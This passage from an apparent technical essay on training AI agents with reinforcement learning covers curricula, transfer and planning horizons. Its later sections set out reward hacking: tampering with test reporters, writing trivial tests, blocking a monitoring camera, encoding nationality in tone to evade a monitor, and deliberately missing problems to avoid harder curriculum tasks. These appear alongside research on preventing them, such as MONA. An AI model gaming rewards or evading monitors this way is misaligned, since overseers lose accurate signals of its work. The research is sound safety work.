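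A curriculum instead changes which tasks the agent receives as it improves. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 small programs that generate unlimited problems and check the answers. The problems include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each program has a difficulty level, such as the length of the list to sort, and training starts at the lowest. When the model gets at least 90% of attempts right at the highest level so far, the software adds a harder one, and once the range of levels reaches a set width, it drops the easiest. The software draws the 400 programs equally often but tracks the difficulty of each separately, so a model might be sorting long lists while it is still on the simplest Sudoku puzzles.

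Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges of difficulty. The adaptive version had the largest share of problems with mixed results and did better on 50 kinds of problem not used in training. Fixed ranges either ran out of useful problems early or included too many unsuitable ones. The adaptive method requires a way to make each problem gradually harder, which is easy for sorting but not for most office or research work.

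A simpler curriculum sorts an existing set of tasks by difficulty. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones second beat the reverse order in nine of the ten combinations of model and environment, but it was the best method they tried in only five. Training on a mixture of difficulty levels or on a single level sometimes did better. For the 7-billion-parameter model in WebShop, for example, the mixture scored 86.5% and the easy-first order 83.0%.

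Some researchers choose training tasks by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a task and the agent's own. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time on a task where the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, its regret is 0.6. Mastered and impossible tasks both have zero regret, so this method avoids filling training with impossible tasks, as choosing those with the lowest scores would. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the software has to estimate it. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) applied regret to two-player games with a method called MAESTRO, which stores high-regret environments for each opponent in a group and keeps training the agent on these pairings. As training went on, the environments it chose had more walls in a laser-tag game and sharper turns in a racing game.

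*EnvHarness* (2026) provides some evidence that targeting an agent's current weaknesses helps in software repair. Its targeted environments led to better results on SWE-bench Verified than equal numbers of ordinary or automatically generated ones. The experiment kept the model's weights fixed and used the environments to write a library of reusable skills, so it supports choosing tasks this way more than it supports any method of reinforcement learning.

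A curriculum also changes the sampling rates, and therefore the objective. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, cites studies in which models trained only on very hard mathematics improved at it but became much worse at simpler programming problems. Zeng and colleagues reduce this risk by designing each environment so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones.

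### Learning across several attempts

Varied tasks can also teach an agent to adapt without any change to its weights. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1, the agent has three attempts at each task, and the working lever changes from task to task. An agent that forgets each attempt averages a total reward of 1.5, while one that remembers the first result averages 2.5, because it is right half the time on the first attempt and always right after that. No fixed preference for one lever could achieve this average, so training favours a general strategy of trying a lever and remembering the result.

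Duan, Schulman and colleagues used this idea in *RL²* (2016). They grouped several episodes of the same randomly drawn task into a "trial" and trained a network whose memory lasted through the trial and reset before the next one. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs because it needed the results of earlier attempts to adapt. It learned strategies for slot-machine problems and found targets in unfamiliar mazes faster on the second attempt than on the first. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the weights slowly over many trials, after which the network could learn a task quickly within a single trial.

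Besides a memory that lasts across attempts, the agent needs a return that includes the later attempts. Suppose a coding agent has three attempts at fixing bugs in the same unfamiliar program and normally succeeds 40% of the time. It could spend the first attempt only reading the code, which would raise its chance of success on each of the other two to 80%.

| | Return from the first attempt alone | Total over three attempts, γ = 1 |
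|---|---|---|
| Try to succeed every time | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Explore first, then try twice | 0 | 1.6 |

If the return covers only one attempt, training discourages exploration even when the agent remembers what it found. In *RL²* the return covered the whole trial, so the trial was the episode in Cotra's terms.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), applied the method on a much larger scale. The team trained a transformer with a long memory on a vast range of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world, using an automatic curriculum to choose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. On new tasks written by people, the agent improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did. All the tasks had the same physics and controls, so the agent was adapting to new goals and rules in a familiar kind of world. A language-model agent can use its context window as the memory if the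 record of earlier attempts, or an adequate summary of it, fits.

### Evidence on transfer to new environments

Researchers test an agent on tasks or environments they kept out of training, because an agent can do well on its training tasks without gaining general skills. These tests measure the agent's abilities, but they don't show whether its motives also carry over.

In a small test, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The model averaged 43.7% over seven test sets after training on one set of questions and 45.5% after training on two. On the five test sets whose questions neither run used, the average rose from 45.6% to 47.1%, although the score on one fell slightly. Training on an easy form of Sudoku also improved scores on some single-turn reasoning tasks, a result the team describes as encouraging but early.

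Larger collections have produced clearer gains. Zeng and colleagues used all 400 of their environments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was no longer improving much from training on its original data. Its average over six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation. In separate runs with up to 256 environments, training on more of them consistently improved results on the 50 held-out ones. The problems all take a single response with no tools, so the study is weak evidence about agents that act over many turns.

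*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares variety with quantity more directly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than the same model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. It was also more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts.

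To train agents that use tools, *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and travel services. Each has its own database and about 35 tools on average, and together they have 10,000 tasks. A language model judges each attempt with the help of code that compares the database before and after. The paper reports that agents trained only in these applications generalised well to three outside tests of tool use. *EnvScaler* (2026), which also generates tool environments automatically, cautions that noisy rewards mislead small models more easily and that what these models learn often fails in new environments.

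The most systematic comparison comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the number of environments, tasks and repeated attempts separately. For a success rate $p$ on held-out tests, they defined the loss as $L = -\log p$ and fitted

$$L - L_\infty = K D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large $D$ became. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. For an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with code, the results were as follows.

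| What the designer increases | Exponent α | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Attempts at each task in each environment | 0.11 | 545 times |

The last figure is far beyond the 32-fold range that He and colleagues tested, but it shows how little repeated attempts add once the agent has made a few at each task. The three exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that they tried. With only a few environments, adding tasks made almost no difference.

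Adding new "worlds", such as different code repositories or websites, also helped more than adding variants of the same one. In the mathematics experiments, every environment was a variant of the same Python tool, but in other subjects the team could separate variants from new worlds. When they replaced 64 variants of one repository with 8 variants each of 8 repositories, keeping the number of software environments at 64, success on unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. The exponent for new worlds was 0.44. The exponent for variants was 0.28, about the same as for new tasks. New worlds probably also take more work to build, since a real repository needs working software and reliable tests before an agent can train on it.

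### Where transfer fails

Xi and colleagues trained each agent in one environment and tested it in all five. WebShop is the simulated shop described earlier. The agent answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts items in TextCraft, does household tasks in ALFWorld and moves around a grid in BabyAI. The table shows how many percentage points each 7-billion-parameter agent gained or lost compared with the original model.

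| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Agents gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others, and scores fell in 5 of the 20 transfers. The largest positive transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. Both require searching, and the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction.

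Training on BabyAI cut the success rate in WebShop from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to rely on the list. WebShop provides no such list, and the agent often failed to produce a valid action there. Further training on BabyAI also lowered the WebShop score of an agent first trained on TextCraft, from 38.3% to 23.0%.

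*Gym-V* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that work with images. Among six categories of single-turn problem, training on geometry transferred least and made some other results worse, because the model had learned a default strategy that was wrong elsewhere. Transfer was rarer and less reliable between multi-turn games than between single-turn problems.

A designer can make some of these habits less useful during training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents transfer better if their training environments contain more information and require more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to the observations consistently improved results in other environments, presumably because the agent had to learn to pick out what mattered.

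An agent can also learn a new environment without losing its skill in an earlier one. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it reached 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86%. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. Because the agent had practised in each of the five environments, these results are mainly evidence that one model can hold several skills at once.

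### Cotra's scaling assumption

Cotra's scenario assumes that human feedback on diverse tasks "scales far", meaning that if developers train larger models on more and harder tasks, without changing the basic method, the models will eventually be able to advance frontier science on their own. She considered this plausible but did not defend it in her essay.

Cotra explained why variety should produce broad skills, starting with language models. A model can memorise a narrow set of texts, or use crude statistics to predict a wide range of texts with moderate accuracy. Neither approach gives high accuracy on many kinds of text, so training leads the model to learn deeper principles that also work in new cases. Cotra expected varied and demanding reinforcement learning tasks to build on this learning in the same way.

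Her explanation fits both the benefit of adding environments and the failure with BabyAI, where a single environment rewarded a habit that worked only there. He and colleagues also found gains were predictable over a modest range. From runs on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, they predicted a success rate of 51.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the computation of the largest run used in the fit. The measured rate was 51.3%. A run that used the same computation mainly for repeated attempts reached 42.9%.

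That test covered only mathematics and code, though, and skills may transfer unusually well between these subjects. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, code and science to how much of each a model reads in pre-training. Training on abstract logic, which is rarer in that data, brings little benefit in other subjects. Some of what looks like general skill from reinforcement learning may therefore be knowledge the model already had.

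Research is also harder to fit into the training setup than the tasks in these experiments. A project can take weeks, its value may still be unclear at the end, and successes may be too rare to learn from. A curriculum needs intermediate tasks that lead towards original research, and these are harder to generate than longer lists to sort.

The transfer experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they may underestimate how well frontier models transfer what they learn to new tasks. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that current agents can complete some long coding tasks, but the tests do not separate the effect of multi-task reinforcement learning from the effects of pre-training and model size.

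The success of this training depends heavily on how far skills need to transfer. Xi and colleagues found large gains within a single environment, WebShop, where training only on easy tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. If developers can train agents on real research tasks, the agents need to generalise only from some research problems to others. In Cotra's scenario, Magma does this by continuing to train Alex on its research work after deployment. The evidence so far makes this route more plausible than relying only on skills from games and puzzles to carry over to research, but it requires enough research tasks and a reliable way to reward good work.

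## Finding how far ahead training pays the agent to plan

Training can teach an agent to give up reward now for more reward later, but only over a limited span of time. Within an episode, that span depends mainly on the discount factor. It can also extend past the end of the episode without the designer noticing.

### Preparation within an episode

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now, or make a preparatory move that earns nothing now and brings a reward of 2 after $d$ timesteps. Preparing has the higher return if

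$$2\gamma^d > 1.$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 if it is delayed by up to 6 timesteps, since 2 × 0.9⁶ is 1.06 and 2 × 0.9⁷ is 0.96.

| γ | Longest delay for which preparing has the higher return |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 6 timesteps |
| 0.95 | 13 timesteps |
| 0.99 | 68 timesteps |
| 1 | Any delay, if the reward arrives before the episode ends |

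A larger reward justifies a longer wait. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth preparing for up to 21 timesteps ahead, about twice the effective horizon. The agent does not have to calculate this, because the basic learning rule makes useful preparation more likely over many episodes.

The same arithmetic applies to preparation the designer would object to. Besides the quick and careful plans for the coupon repair, the agent could follow a third plan, in which it spends 14 turns finding and altering the program that reports test results. It then submits on turn 15 and gets the reward 95% of the time.

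| Plan | Chance of reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, 5 turns | 60% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Careful, 15 turns | 90% | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Tampering, 15 turns | 95% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

No value of γ makes the careful plan the best of the three. A γ low enough to discourage tampering also discourages careful work, because both take 15 turns.

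This sort of tampering is an example of multi-step reward hacking, as described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent follows an undesired strategy that brings a high return, and at least two of its steps are necessary but not sufficient alone. Here, a faulty repair earns reward only if the agent first alters the test program and then submits the repair. Single-step reward hacking takes only one undesired action, such as giving an answer that flatters the user. Multi-step hacks can be harder to detect, because each step may look harmless and an early step can undermine the checks on later ones.

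Longer tasks may therefore bring more reward hacking, a possibility that *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises but leaves for future work. Short horizons also have a drawback. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that dialogue models trained on the reward for their next response tend to neglect the conversation as a whole. In that study, training on whole conversations did not stop the hacking. The reward model's score kept rising while results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, improved and then declined. The dialogue model also used some of the same tricks as in single-response training, such as asking several questions at once.

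### One-step training with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to discourage exploits that take many steps without also discouraging useful preparation. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent one step at a time and adds to each step's reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. A step ends with a reward or a response from the environment, so a coding agent's step could be one turn.

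Under MONA, the best policy is the one that chooses, in each state,

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. With a policy-gradient algorithm, the software splits each episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual update.

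In the preparation example, an overseer who expects the later reward of 2 might give the preparatory move an approval of 1.5. That is more than the immediate reward of 1, so the agent learns to prepare even though its training ignores everything after the current step. Now suppose the agent opens the program that reports test results. An overseer who sees no use in this step gives it no approval, even without recognising the tampering, and the reward for the eventual submission does not reinforce it.

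Approval can, in principle, produce very good policies. Suppose γ is 1 and the approval equals the expected value of the next state under some expert's policy $\pi_E$. The agent then maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s_{t+1})\big] = Q^{\pi_E}(s_t, a),$$

the return from taking action $a$ now and following the expert afterwards. Choosing the best action by this measure in every state gives a policy at least as good as the expert's, whereas perfect imitation would only equal it. If the expert's policy is optimal, so is the agent's. A real overseer has only rough estimates of these values.

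### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the difference with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could get more reward by setting that variable directly. Everitt and colleagues had proved that, for a single decision, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a reward that counts for that decision.

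The theorem for MONA lists the variables that meet this condition when the agent takes action $a_t$. In the diagram, $s_t$ is the state that $a_t$ directly affects.

| Training method | Incentive to control | No incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | All states $s_t, \dots, s_T$ and all rewards $r_t, \dots, r_T$ | None of these |
| MONA | $s_t$, $r^I_t$ and $r^A_t$ | Later states $s_{t+1}, \dots, s_T$ and later rewards $r_{t+1}, \dots, r_T$ |

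The proof traces the arrows from the action to the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the path $a_t \rightarrow s_t \rightarrow s_{t+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_k \rightarrow r_k$ connects the action to every later reward. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for the decision are $r^I_t$ and $r^A_t$, and both come directly from $s_t$. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect either of these rewards.

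The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, perhaps by making a useless action look promising, but none to prepare a deception that would raise its approval ten steps later. The theorem covers the incentives that the training objective creates and does not guarantee how a trained network will behave. A model might still carry out a multi-step hack because of habits or a "character" it acquired elsewhere.

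### The test-writing experiment

The team tried MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in a two-step programming task. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model being trained also got up to 1 for writing the right number of tests. The team weighted the total for the test-writing step by 0.1.

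The reward for the program was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. There were 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems, each of which also had tests that the agent did not write. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so it was prompted to act as a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement during training.

The agent could cheat by writing correct but trivial tests. For example, diverse tests might lead to a 150-character program that passes 80% of them, while trivial tests might allow a 50-character program that passes them all.

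| | Diverse tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward for the program | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Credit to test-writing, ordinary training with γ = 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit to test-writing, MONA | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the program's reward back to the test-writing step. Across ten random seeds, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but programs that did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its only test was a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Leaving out the sort also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, the ordinarily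 trained agent's programs usually returned a constant.

The immediate reward did not favour diverse tests, so the MONA agent's broader tests probably came from habits the model already had. MONA removed the pressure to abandon those habits. A model without them might need an overseer that also judges test coverage.

### The camera-blocking experiment

Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world, allows longer exploits. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants it to push in only one box. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both in.

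If the intended solution takes 10 steps, it returns 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 25 steps, it returns 1.75. With γ = 1, the exploit would lose its advantage only if it took at least 100 more steps than the intended solution, and episodes last at most 50.

The team simulated the overseer by finding the best policy for the intended reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. They used that policy's value function as the overseer's approval, sometimes adding random noise. They then computed the agent's policy for different planning horizons, from one step up to the whole episode.

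With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent never learned the exploit, while longer horizons made it more common. The agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably when approval was noisy, and to solve it at all when there was no approval. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking.

The team also trained neural networks with PPO, ten times for each method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the data the team released.

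| Final behaviour | Ordinary PPO | PPO with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and exploits the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In a further test, MONA training started from an agent that always used the exploit. The agent unlearned it in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the intended behaviour. MONA therefore changed which behaviour training reinforced, as well as which behaviour the agent tried.

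The approval in these runs was unrealistically good because it came from a reward function that already penalised the exploit. Heath tried approval from small classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original PPO runs, and most of Heath's settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so these results don't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

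### How much approval can depend on results

Approval has to come from the overseer's own prediction, because approval based on actual results can bring the hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a third experiment, where a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent received 1 for matching that decision and −1 for not matching it, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

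The agent given ordinary training scored above 0.4. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the stated nationality barely affected its decisions.

The team then replaced the overseer's judgement with an actual result. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality, even with one-step training, because the right tone influenced the frozen model's decision. The same problem could arise when developers use continuations to label the steps of mathematical solutions, since those labels also depend on results.

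The safest overseer in the team's ranking judges whether a step would help the overseer finish the task without the agent, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. The main experiments use a less restrictive overseer, who predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. An overseer who runs the whole episode and uses its final reward is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

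### Costs and limits

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacking. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer, so the designer has to keep steps short enough to evaluate and use other methods to catch hacks within them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, but they call this a pragmatic argument.

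Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, rejecting such a move would be a pure loss, because the agent is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what the designer wants. Where the reward is unreliable, a strategy that nobody understands may be an exploit, and avoiding it may be worth some loss of performance.

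A designer can compromise by counting the rewards for the next $M$ steps and using approval for everything later. Unlike a discount factor, this gives nearby rewards nearly full weight and distant ones none. Longer horizons usually bring higher returns and more opportunities for hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem where an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent with a short horizon can also carry out a long exploit if the first steps happen to earn immediate reward and the rest fits within its horizon.

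Ordinary training doesn't always find multi-step strategies either. In another of the team's experiments, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. They sometimes tried this, but they always returned to competitive bidding.

In 2025, the MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. METR's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol only partly fit this view, because METR detected the cheating but could not reliably measure the model's ability. The evidence for MONA still comes from two-step language tasks and a small grid environment, and no published test shows how much performance a coding agent trained with MONA would lose over 60 turns.

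### Two meanings of "episode"

A one-step objective or a limit on the episode restricts planning only if what happens afterwards has no effect on training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit a designer would naturally choose, such as a game of chess or one coding task. The incentivised episode is the span over which training pressures the agent to optimise. Training does not directly penalise an agent for ignoring what its actions cause after that span.

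For example, if training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update depends on anything that happens after 1 July. If each update depends only on the reward from a ten-minute task, the incentivised episode is much shorter. An agent trained this way might still come to care about later results for some other reason, but it would not need to in order to get a high reward.

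The two episodes have the same length when the environment resets completely and each action's credit depends only on its own episode. The incentivised episode is longer only if an action influences something beyond the reset and training responds to that influence, and either condition can hold without the other.

### How influence crosses a reset

For example, a coding agent could spend a turn saving a useful script on a shared computer for its next task. In REINFORCE, the delay reduces the return for that turn, but the return does not include the later benefit, so the basic update does not favour saving the script.

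GRPO can reward an attempt for damaging files that other attempts share, because each attempt's score depends on the others' results. Suppose four of ten attempts would succeed, which gives each success a score of about +1.22. If one successful attempt also damages files that the other three need, it becomes the only success. The group average falls to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.3, so the successful attempt's score rises to (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = +3. Subtracting an average leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged only if the agent's action can't affect that average, and here it can. Likewise, an attempt that saves a script that helps the others lowers its own score.

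Even when no files survive a reset, training can also credit actions in one task for reward in the next, if a critic bootstraps from the next task's first observation. With γ below 1, the agent then has a reason to finish early, so that the next task's reward is discounted less.

A designer may deliberately extend the incentivised episode by revising rewards later. The training software could give a repair a provisional reward of 1 on submission, then change it to 0 and update the agent again if the code breaks within a month. Training would then favour repairs that last, even if the coding session took only an hour, but it would also favour repairs whose faults stay hidden for a month. Using later information improves the reward but gives the agent an incentive to influence whatever that information depends on.

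Selection among several agents can also carry credit across a reset. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents, each with its own persistent computer, and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. An agent that saves useful scripts may score better over many tasks and so be more likely to be kept, even though no individual update rewarded the saving. Choosing the best saved version of a model by its long-run score has a similar effect but involves far less selection.

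An agent's behaviour can also affect its later training data. In the curriculum of Zeng and colleagues, the software adds harder problems once the model gets 90% right at the current level. Suppose an agent could pass that threshold but would then succeed only half the time on the harder problems. It could stay at 89% and keep a higher average reward by making a few deliberate mistakes. Each mistake lowers the reward for its own episode, so the ordinary update discourages such mistakes. But a process that selected agents by average reward over many episodes could favour an agent that made them.

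### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training responds to incentives like these. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would learn the behaviour no more often than chance. Changing the training method can "reveal" a hidden incentive.

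The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each timestep, it cooperates or defects without observing what it did before.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it gives a higher return if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which in effect makes each timestep a separate episode. An agent trained only for the present reward should defect, even though always defecting averages −0.5 per timestep and always cooperating averages 0.

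With REINFORCE alone, agents almost always learned to defect. The previous action changes the reward, but for a fixed policy it is independent of the agent's current choice. Its effect therefore averages out of the update, leaving only the immediate loss of reward from cooperating.

The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Although the rewards and discount factor were the same as before, agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent selection. At the end of an interval, a learner that has been cooperating gets 0, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5, so selection tends to copy the cooperator.

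Population-based training led learners to cooperate even when selection took place after every timestep. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so its present reward partly reflects its earlier choice. To separate this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over an interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one timestep.

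They tested the effect of correlation with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. With γ = 0 and no selection among agents, 10 of 30 runs still learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that keeps defecting mostly receives a reward of −0.5, while one that keeps cooperating mostly receives 0. The agent's value estimates therefore mix the effect of the current action with that of earlier ones. The team had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that Q-learning often fails this way.

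As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperated, the next to use that copy received the benefit. This "context swapping" stopped learners from cooperating most of the time in the Q-learning runs, and reduced cooperation to near the baseline in most of the others. But with ten learners and selection at every timestep, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

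The team also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and each type became more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. It could improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing the users so that they became easier to predict.

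In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users sooner. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, so tests on weaker learners would have missed the problem. Context swapping did not help, perhaps because the copies of the service ended up with different users and needed different predictions. The simulation was crude and the team had built in the effects on users, so the results are evidence of how selection changes a learner's behaviour but don't measure how much real news services change their readers.

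### Checking a training setup

To check how far ahead a setup rewards planning, a designer can first list everything that survives a reset. For a coding agent, this might include files, caches, accounts, messages to other people and notes from earlier tasks. The training system also keeps the model's weights, the critic, stored episodes, provisional rewards and the success rates that determine which tasks come next. Restoring the agent's computer to its original state clears only some of these.

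For each item, the designer then checks whether an action could change it in a way that raises later reward, and whether that reward could affect the credit that action receives.

| What survives | How an action could raise later reward | How training could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Files on an agent's own computer | Saving a script for later tasks | Selection among agents by long-run score |
| A provisional reward | Hiding a fault until after the final review | An update from the revised reward |
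| Success rates in a curriculum | Missing some problems to avoid harder ones | Selection among agents by average reward |
| A critic that ignores resets | Ending one task early to begin another | Credit for the next task's estimated value |

Such a list may be incomplete, so the designer should also test the whole training process in a small environment. Each episode could offer a choice to save, which lowers the current episode's reward by 0.5 and raises the next episode's by 1. An agent that maximizes reward within each episode would never save, but always saving earns an average of 0.5 more per episode than never saving. The test should use the same algorithm, selection method and rules for choosing tasks as the real training, because any of these could reveal the incentive to save.

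Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. In the first, the extra reward goes to a randomly chosen agent, so saving no longer benefits the agent that saved. If saving becomes common only when the same agent benefits, training is probably rewarding influence across the reset. In the second, the return covers both episodes, so saving should become common. If it doesn't, the agent may be unable to learn to save, and its failure to save in the main test would mean little. A language model might also save from the start because saving seems sensible, so the designer should measure how training changes the saving rate.

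The designer also needs enough runs to detect the incentive. If a third of runs would reveal it, as with Q-learning, the chance that none does is 13% with five runs and about 2% with ten. The news simulation results also suggest repeating the test with stronger agents.

If saving becomes more common, the designer can reset whatever carries the benefit into later episodes or change how training assigns credit. If the designer does neither, the linked episodes work as one longer episode, and they have to check the rewards and the opportunities for reward hacking over that whole span.

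## Judging what the trained agent pursues

A training objective determines which behaviour the updates strengthen. The trained agent may pursue that objective, pursue some other aim that led to the same behaviour, or have no overall aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention an example from Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Running to the right and looking for the coin earned the same reward, so more training on those levels could not have corrected the mistake.

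Similarly, an agent trained with a discount factor is not necessarily impatient. Training with γ = 0.95 per turn favours the quick coupon repair over the careful one, but the resulting agent may hurry because it values early reward or because it has learned that users dislike waiting. These two kinds of agent could behave differently once a user says there is no rush.

### Cotra's argument about behaviour

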